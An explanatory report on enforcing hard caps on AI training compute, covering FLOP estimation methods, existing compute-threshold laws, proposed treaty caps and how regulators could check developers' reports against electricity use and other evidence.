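# Enforcing hard caps on AI training compute without hardware verification

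## What is a hard cap on training compute, and what must be known to enforce it?

A hard cap on training compute is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Enforcing such a rule is harder than writing it, because the authority has to find out how much arithmetic companies and governments have done on their own machines, some of which they may never have reported.

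The AI models at issue are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a pattern called the architecture. In training, a computer runs examples through the model (mostly text, cut into short pieces called tokens) and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Developers usually begin with one long run, known as pre-training, and refine the result in later stages, known as post-training. In inference, a computer uses the finished model to answer a question without changing the parameters.

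Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and both run on AI chips, which are built to do many such multiplications at once. Analysts usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", based on their speed relative to the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Operators link thousands of chips into a cluster and house it in a data centre that supplies power and cooling.

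Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. It is the total over every chip and every day of the run. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a rate, the speed of a chip or a cluster. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an A100, the H100's predecessor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

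### Two ways to count

One method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at 20% to 60% for language models.

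The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count.

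Erben and colleagues apply the second formula to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. For 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens (a count inferred from their result), the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP given by a detailed calculation.

To turn a cap into chips and days, take an H100 with a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s (990 TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit number format common in training, and a utilisation of 40%. It then does 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Ten thousand of them do 3.4 × 10²³ a day and reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. The same arithmetic fills in the other cases:

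| Size of run | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 292 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 years | 292 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 800 years | 80 years | 8 years | 292 days |

Erben and colleagues report that large training runs usually last two to four months, and think it unlikely that they will exceed a year. A violator training for a full year would need about 80,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, 800 to reach 10²⁵, and 80 to reach 10²⁴. So the lower the cap, the smaller the collections of chips the authority has to worry about.

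These figures are uncertain because they depend on chip utilisation and number format. At 20% utilisation the 29-day run takes 58 days, and at 60% it takes 19. Switching to an 8-bit number format roughly doubles the chip's peak speed, which could halve the time again. An inspector who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, could therefore misjudge the total compute several-fold. With better information the two methods agree more closely. Across 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues compare, they differ by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide spread. Erben and colleagues treat both methods as approximations and suggest that regulators allow a margin of error. A factor of two hardly matters for a rule that sorts models by order of magnitude, but it matters a good deal for a hard cap, where it can determine whether a run is legal.

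Neither formula specifies which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because post-training usually used around 1% as much compute when they wrote. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, weakened that reason by citing an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. They propose counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and excluding abandoned experiments. Even under this rule, if a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model, the total could be counted as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component by default, though they concede that developers could hide compute this way. Under a hard cap, that default would encourage developers to build large models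 from components that each stay within the cap.

### A ban, a duty to report, a limit on machines

A hard cap makes it unlawful to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, however carefully the developer tests the result. A reporting threshold allows larger runs but requires the developer to notify someone or document something. The European Union's AI Act uses this kind of threshold. A developer whose general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and take steps against serious risks, and may then put it on the market.

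A capacity cap instead limits how many chips, or how much FLOP/s, one owner or site may hold, whatever the chips are doing. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a total in FLOP measures the work a customer has done over a period, which is what a limit on training runs needs, while a rate in FLOP/s measures the customer's capacity at a given moment. A rule about capacity can also require only reporting rather than set a limit, as a US rule for very large clusters did between 2023 and early 2025.

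A capacity cap cannot stop a patient violator, but it slows one down. Passing 10²⁵ FLOP takes most of a year with 1,000 H100s, which gives an inspector time to notice, but only three days with 100,000. A capacity cap is also simpler to check than a cap on training, since counting chips is easier than establishing what they computed. However, it restricts companies that train nothing. A company that answers questions for millions of users needs many chips for inference, which a cap on training would not restrict.

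### Why rule-makers turn to compute

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, sets out the case for regulating compute. Large-scale training requires it. It is detectable because big clusters take up space and draw a lot of power. It is excludable because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. It is also quantifiable, as described above. Finally, the supply is concentrated, since one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

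Detectability is the least reliable of these because it depends on clusters being large. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that an operator who splits a cluster into small enough parts removes the heat and power signals that would reveal it.

Another advantage of a cap is that it can be defined without testing a model. A ban on models with some dangerous ability would need a reliable test for that ability, and the test could be run only after such a model existed. A developer can calculate training compute from the plan for the run. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know one to three weeks before the main run begins whether a model will cross a threshold. A prohibition can therefore apply before training starts.

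The objection to a compute cap is that compute is a poor proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, but argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take. A threshold will catch some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. *Beyond Training* (2026) repeats four ways, first set out by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier-level abilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model already trained, or use more compute when running a model, which requires no extra training.

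This objection is stronger against a hard cap than against a reporting threshold, because a reporting rule that catches a harmless model only takes some of the developer's time, while a cap prevents anyone from having the model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) grant in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a limit of the form "fewer than X FLOP" may miss the policy goal behind it. They respond that rule-makers who cannot target that goal precisely may need a cautious limit, which they should review from time to time. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad one thinks the worst models could be, which no method of counting FLOP can determine.

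### What the authority has to know

Existing rules offer little help with enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check whether developers report compute accurately or disclose the runs they should.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from a simple principle: wherever enough computing capacity exists to break the rule, that capacity must be under control. They write about international agreements, but a national authority would face the same work, and it comes in three parts:

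- **Keep known chips from forbidden use.** The authority knows where the data centre is and has to make sure that no unlawful run takes place inside it.
- **Keep new chips from leaving the system.** Every chip in scope has to go from the factory to a place that the authority monitors.
- **Find the chips that are already hidden.** Owners will declare most existing chips when the rule takes effect. The authority has to look for the rest.

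If the authority can track every new chip from the factory, it needs to search for hidden chips only once, at the start, because the hidden stock cannot grow. If chips leak out of the supply chain, the authority has to keep searching.

They also differ in what an authority can do if the more sophisticated methods fail. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that it can cut the power to a known data centre. Governments can halt production of new chips, since only a handful of factories and suppliers matter. Both measures would be drastic, but they would work. There is no such fallback for hidden chips, because an authority must find them before it can cut their power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty,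 any of which may stop an inspector before technical limits do, and it does not consider consumer graphics cards.

A second distinction, which applies to all three parts, is between a developer that makes a false declaration and one that makes none. Erben and colleagues call the first under-reporting and the second non-declaring, and the evidence against each is different. For example, under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a company with 10,000 H100s in a data centre that the authority knows about might report a run of 26 days, which comes to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is legal, but let it continue for 60 days and reach 2 × 10²⁵. The authority can test the report by comparing it with the electricity bill, or by asking for the number of parameters and tokens and checking whether the two formulas agree. If the company never mentions the run, the authority has no figure to check and must notice that a declaration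 is missing.

An undeclared training run can take place in a declared data centre or a secret one. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, treat these as separate problems. Their remedy for declared data centres is compute accounting, which means showing that permitted work explains all the chip-hours available there, while a secret data centre first has to be found.

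Baker and colleagues warn that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. A violator might also break a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP by using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the unexplained hours of a known data centre and as much again on hidden chips, although neither amount exceeds the cap alone. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for instance checking each part against half the limit.

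### The tools, and what "hardware verification" means

The methods that researchers have proposed differ most usefully in how close they come to the chip.

Records and remote observation are the methods furthest from the data centre. They include developers' own reports, the billing and usage logs of cloud companies (which rent out computing power), sales and shipping papers, electricity records and satellite images, as well as information from whistleblowers, employees who agree to interviews, and intelligence agencies' sources. None of these methods requires equipment inside the data centre, and an outside government can use some of them without the owner's consent. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people a violator has to tell about the violation and how loyal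 they are.

Checks made from outside the chip require access to the building. Inspectors can count chips and read serial numbers. Technicians can install cameras, power meters, and taps that copy the data passing between chips. Owners could add some of these devices to the chips they already have. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that power meters and bandwidth monitors record energy use and communication patterns over time but cannot verify the content of the computation.

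On-chip mechanisms are security functions that the manufacturer builds into the chip. One example is secure boot, which aims to let a chip run only approved system software. With the right software, a chip could keep a signed log of its work for a verifier to examine. Baker and colleagues think this approach offers the clearest view of what a chip has done. But they also see unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and they expect that attackers could break the versions now on sale.

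"Hardware verification" here means only mechanisms on the chip. Other writers use such terms more loosely, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board also counts add-on power meters as hardware mechanisms. The narrow definition matters for a cap because it distinguishes cases where the chip itself provides a trustworthy record of the computation from cases where the authority has to infer the computation from outside. A location check described by Avellar and Grunewald is hard to classify this way. It estimates where a chip is from the time the chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. The method relies on a secret key inside the chip, but it shows only the chip's location, and a chip in the right place can still be running a forbidden job.

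Experts disagree on whether on-chip mechanisms could ever be secure enough for rival states to rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for hardware-based verification that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

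## Does any law cap training compute, and what caps have been proposed?

The best-known laws that count training compute use it to decide which developers must report, test or take precautions, but they do not limit how large a run can be. Hard caps are still proposals, and the strictest is a thousand times lower than the most permissive.

### Laws that count compute without capping it

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which triggers the duties described earlier. The European Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that training compute for frontier systems, the most capable at any given time, has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, and Erben and colleagues recommend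 raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. A hard cap would instead have to be lowered as algorithms improve.

The Act also leaves much AI training unregulated. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that surpasses people in all areas, Aguirre (2025) criticizes the Act for weak enforcement over American companies and for exempting military AI. He adds that it restricts what developers may deploy in the EU, not what they may develop. These gaps would defeat a cap, because a model that the cap's advocates consider too dangerous to build is no safer if an army trains it or its owner never sells it in Europe.

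The United States had a compute reporting rule from October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it. The order called for reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations a second (roughly 100,000 H100s) with links of over 100 gigabits a second. It also called on American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as evidence that compute reporting is administratively workable, but concedes that nobody tested it on a developer who wanted to deceive.

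California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that used a compute threshold (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2024). Aguirre calls the bill "quite low-touch" and says that most AI companies opposed it, publicly or privately. In 2025 the state enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which imposes transparency duties on developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations but does not cap training compute. Britain relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute.

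In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't specify a compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a ban could work in practice and includes a cap on training compute.

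### Four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI and found a compute limit in only four. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Another is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, which designs a "Compute Pause Button". The other two are Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues. According to Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* would send all frontier development through a single international body. He would endorse that too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan.

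| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Approval, licence or report above | Limit on speed or cluster size | The same in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training older models) | 10²² FLOP | Larger clusters only in monitored facilities | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No fixed figure; 10²⁵ FLOP as an example | None stated | None stated | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Forbidden above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ | 10,000 and 100 |
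| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Forbidden above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, report above 10¹⁸ | 100,000 and 1,000 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop training runs above some critical level of compute, but they do not say what it is. They mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of an "initial ceiling" that triggers higher scrutiny, which is closer to a reporting threshold. However, Koopmanschap and Barten list that figure as a strict limit in the proposal, which Koopmanschap co-wrote.

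The last column uses the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Aguirre likewise equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, and adds that about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also reach it. A tenfold gap between the two chips is plausible only if one counts the B200's operations in a lower-precision format, so a limit in FLOP/s has to specify the format. Scher and colleagues avoid this ambiguity for training totals by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

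Aguirre's speed limit applies to an AI system in use, to stop it from operating too fast. Under his rule, a company could own a million H100s if no single system used more than about 100,000 at once. The MIRI draft's size limit of 16 restricts where chips may be located, regardless of how they are used.

### Why 10²⁴, and why 10²⁷

Scher and colleagues use compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities, which they would rather limit directly. They set the ban at a level where they expect models trained with 2025 algorithms to be safe, with some margin for better algorithms. Developers have already exceeded that level. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Their precedent for a limit below the existing maximum is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

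The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of those existing models. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, so no authority can stop people from running them, though an authority may still be able to stop people from improving them much. Under the draft, any further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training and may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

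The lower figures were chosen for more practical reasons. A cluster of 16 H100s takes about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so a hobbyist would not reach that total by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers best guesses that need further study.

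Aguirre chose 10²⁷ because it exceeded the compute of any system trained by March 2025, and he says a larger or smaller number might be better. He wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but concedes that it would probably not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it were quite low. He would address that danger with other rules, including strict liability for developers and licences that depend on a model's abilities.

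He also counts more computation than most regulators would. His total includes every computation that contributed to a model's output, such as preparing the data, fine-tuning, and training any larger model whose answers the developer used as training material. He leaves out only trial models that people examined and discarded. This would prevent developers from evading the cap by assembling a large model from separately trained components. However, an inspector would have to trace the history of each model and dataset, which is much more work than measuring one run.

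A lower cap is harder to enforce because it takes fewer chips to break. A year-long run needs about 80,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only about 80 to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that below 100 the search "may start to become quite difficult". If they are right, inspectors might well miss a cluster large enough to break the strictest cap. A cap of 10²⁷ is far easier to police, but it would have allowed every model that existed when Aguirre proposed it.

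### What the plans assume about checking

Aguirre expects verification to need only a handful of large companies to cooperate, because few firms make AI chips and the machines that produce them. In his plan, chips in any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", who could withhold it. He argues that current chips have the features needed for a first version, which would work much like remotely locking a stolen phone.

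His timetable, however, starts the cap before the hardware controls are in place. The US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Within about a year, it would require developers to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and chip makers to add the controls. An agreement with China and other chip-making countries would follow, and in the last phase the chips would report directly to an international agency. In the early phases, the authority would depend on companies' good-faith estimates, with no hardware to confirm them.

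Al Ramiah and colleagues rely even more on hardware. They favour chips that count their own operations and halt at a limit, but estimate that the most secure version needs several years of research. A firmware version, which would stop a chip until its owner obtained a new licence, might be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. They also concede that a limit on each chip or device would not stop someone from splitting a large run into smaller ones.

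According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither of these two plans includes a method for finding hidden chips. That is a serious omission, because controls built into new chips do nothing about older chips in undeclared buildings. Miotti and colleagues propose satellite and aerial surveillance, power-use monitoring and on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose all of these, plus whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies' human sources.

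### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft is the most detailed plan for enforcing a cap before trusted chips exist. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states could join later. The council would decide by consensus, and any member could veto decisions made by a technical body that coordinates inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

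A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the data centre, would then check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities, and could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

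Most of the work would be gathering the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and register its location, type and size. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Anyone moving chips would need approval and 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. Chip factories that could not be monitored would have to stop production.

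Inspectors would have continuous access to the monitored sites, supported by cameras and measurements of power and heat. If they still could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. Scher and colleagues consider this physical access unavoidable for now because security on current chips is too limited. They estimate that mechanisms good enough to monitor chips remotely would take two to five years to develop, and more time to deploy.

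The draft also restricts research, more than any other proposal in the table does. Scher and colleagues argue that if algorithms keep improving, developers will eventually reach dangerous capabilities below any enforceable cap. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work, and they propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Whether this would succeed is far from clear, since an idea for a better algorithm leaves no trace comparable to a data centre's.

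Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to directly disrupting a project. A country could withdraw after a year's notice, but would have to give up its large clusters or permanently disable them. The hardest case is a government that joins and then cheats. Scher and colleagues admit that gathering the chips may not give enough assurance if a state sabotages the search in its own territory. They would then rely on foreign intelligence and on challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at another party's request.

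No government is ready to sign this agreement, so Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage route to it, as a possible scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration on responsible AI, early research on verification, and limited disclosures about chips. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres, and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate the cap in the third stage, while testing ways to verify how chips are used, and bring it into force in the fourth. The last two stages cover research on making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

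Until the fourth stage, the two countries would have a reporting threshold but no cap. The delay would let each side compare the other's declarations with its own intelligence before much depended on them, but it would also give a government time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues see the same trade-off in a phased version of the chip search, in which countries would declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 within the following thirty. They point out that arms-control treaties have often been shaped by what inspectors could detect. The 1963 test ban, for instance, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

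### The case against a cap

A country that adopts a cap alone loses ground to its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without global enforcement, might gain a couple of years. They use these figures to argue for a worldwide agreement, but an opponent could use them to argue against any cap adopted before one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even a worldwide agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, ending the American lead, burdening industry and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors.

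Another objection concerns the power that enforcement gives to governments. Aguirre admits that, within a single country, his plan "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in ten people or fewer, and that safeguards such as multilateral control could limit the abuse. This reply assumes that superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon, and someone who doubts that has little reason to accept the monitoring.

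A compute cap would also lose its usefulness quickly, Aguirre writes, if the most capable AI systems followed the trend in image recognition. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance on that task fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He still thinks the time gained would be worth having.

Others dispute the need for a long halt. Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the research on making later systems safe, so a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues grant that this could work if the companies were far more cautious than they are now, but object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may already be unsafe to rely on. They also doubt that society can build defences and adapt, as it does with most dangerous technologies, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may take far fewer resources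 to carry out than to stop.

The MIRI plan can also be criticized as too lenient because it leaves existing chips in place. A country that openly broke the agreement could therefore start a forbidden run before others had time to respond. Dismantling the chips and the factories could extend the time needed to start such a run to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because they want people to be able to keep using today's AI, and they are counting on governments to act fast when inspectors raise the alarm.

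## How far can developers' own reports be trusted?

Every plan for a cap on training compute starts with figures that developers supply. An authority can check these figures against each other to catch careless mistakes and clumsy lies. These checks are much weaker against a developer who falsifies the figures carefully, and they can't detect a run that a developer doesn't declare.

### What a developer would declare

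Developers learn gradually how much compute a run will take. Erben and colleagues list six points at which they could notify an authority:

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough number of parameters, maximum compute available |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary plan |
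| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results of small test runs |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips committed to the run |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final total |

They recommend the fourth point, when the developer is fairly certain of the total compute but has not yet used most of it. In their summary, this notice comes somewhat earlier, three to four weeks before training. A fuller report would follow when training ends, and another when the model is final.

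The first notice would include the number and type of chips for each phase of training, the expected utilisation and number format, and the shortest and longest planned duration. The developer would also explain how it estimated total compute and give a timeline with milestones. Afterwards it would replace the forecasts with measurements. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. This saves a lot of work, but averages are easier to invent than 100,000 logs that have to be consistent with each other.

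The *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU's reporting duty. Developers should estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. In the notice, they give the total to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. Developers who expect to stay below the threshold must keep tracking their compute in case they pass it.

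A hard cap could not use that deadline, because 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. Developers would have to file before starting and then report a running total, so that an inspector could stop the run before it exceeded the cap. Even this assumes that a run has a clear start. Some developers may be moving towards updating their models continually. For them, Erben and colleagues would require notice when a developer decides to begin a training programme that will pass the threshold within a set period.

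### Checking one estimate against another

Consider again the company that has 10,000 H100s and faces a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. It reports a run of 26 days but actually trains for 60. Suppose it declares a utilisation of 40% in a 16-bit format, 150 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. An inspector could make three estimates:

1. **From the machines.** 10,000 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.25 million seconds = 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
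2. **From the model.** 6 × 150 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. **From energy use.** The inspector divides the electricity used by the average power per chip to get chip-hours, then multiplies by speed and utilisation. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a bill for 20.2 million kilowatt-hours implies 14.4 million chip-hours, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

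The first two estimates agree to within about 1%, but both are false. The electricity bill reveals the lie, because 10,000 chips provide only 6.2 million chip-hours in 26 days and would each have had to draw 3.2 kilowatts to use that much electricity. The company must now explain another 8.2 million chip-hours. It might claim that the chips were answering customers' questions after training ended, which the bill alone cannot disprove.

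A more careful liar would report the 60 days and the electricity use truthfully, but claim a utilisation of 17.5% and 10 trillion tokens when the true figures were 40% and about 23 trillion. All three estimates would then come to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The claimed utilisation is slightly below the usual range of 20% to 60%, which might make an inspector suspicious but would not prove the report false.

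Erben and colleagues propose the energy check but do not work through an example. They acknowledge that an authority cannot detect fraudulent reporting by comparing estimates. The developer supplies the inputs, and verifying them directly would require access to the hardware. Even the energy figure may come from the developer, since the AI Act asks for a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. The check is more useful when someone other than the developer, such as an electricity company or a cloud provider, supplies an input.

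### How much error a cap can tolerate

Honest estimates can also disagree. According to Erben and colleagues, the hardware and parameter methods can differ by up to a factor of two, especially when someone has to guess an input. One possible cause is a common memory-saving technique in which chips discard intermediate results and recompute them later. The EU guidelines don't require developers to count this repeated work, but the chips still perform it. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter to the usual six, so a hardware estimate based on how busy the chips were could be a third too high.

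Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, which is far too loose a threshold for enforcing a cap. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could perform 8 × 10²⁵, eight times the limit, and report 9 × 10²⁴ without exceeding that threshold. An authority enforcing the cap would need to investigate once the gap reached a factor of two, or even less, and would then spend much of its time investigating honest mistakes.

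A cap would also need a rule for estimates that fall on either side of the limit. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, the hardware method gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ and the parameter method gives 7 × 10²⁴. The ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit. The geometric mean, which Erben and colleagues recommend in their main text, is 9.9 × 10²⁴, and the harmonic mean, which they recommend in an annex, is 9.3 × 10²⁴. Both would make the run legal. It would be safer to use the higher estimate unless the developer can explain the difference.

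The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵. To be confident that no honest developer exceeded 10²⁵, an authority would have to refuse runs with estimates above about 7.7 × 10²⁴. If it allowed for errors of a factor of two, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁴, and developers could use only half of their legal allowance.

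### What counts towards the total

Better measurement does not settle which computation to include. The European Commission asks developers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Besides direct updates to the parameters, Erben and colleagues would count any computation that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. An invented project shows how much the choice matters under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. The figures are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap is 10:

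| Work | Heim and Koessler (pre-training only) | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Generating private synthetic data | – | – | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Training the larger model that wrote the data | – | – | – | 8.0 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **8.0** | **10.5** | **18.5** |
| **Within the cap?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

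In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Making the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both. The Commission's annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning, but its general rule appears to cover it. Developers may leave out the training of a separate "reward model", which scores the attempts.

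Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has produced. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it if other developers could reuse the data, as they could reuse text written by a person. The European Commission counts that compute if the data is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. In the example, the developer could therefore bring the total down to 8.0 and make the project legal by publishing its dataset, without changing the model.

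Distillation means training one model to imitate another, usually larger, model. The European Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model, but Aguirre would. This omission matters less if the larger model also had to comply with the cap. But if the larger model was trained before the cap took effect, or in a country without one, developers could pass on some of its abilities to new models that stayed within the limit.

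For models built by combining others, the European Commission counts the compute that went into the combined parameters. This closes the mixture-of-experts loophole that Erben and colleagues leave open.

Continued training is harder to handle because it may involve several companies. If the original developer trains a model further, even after release, the European Commission adds the new compute to the old total. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes it, and a second company trains it further with 2.9 × 10²⁴. The final model has taken 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither company would have to report passing 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would require notice once the combined total was reasonably certain to pass the threshold, and a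 cap would need a similar rule.

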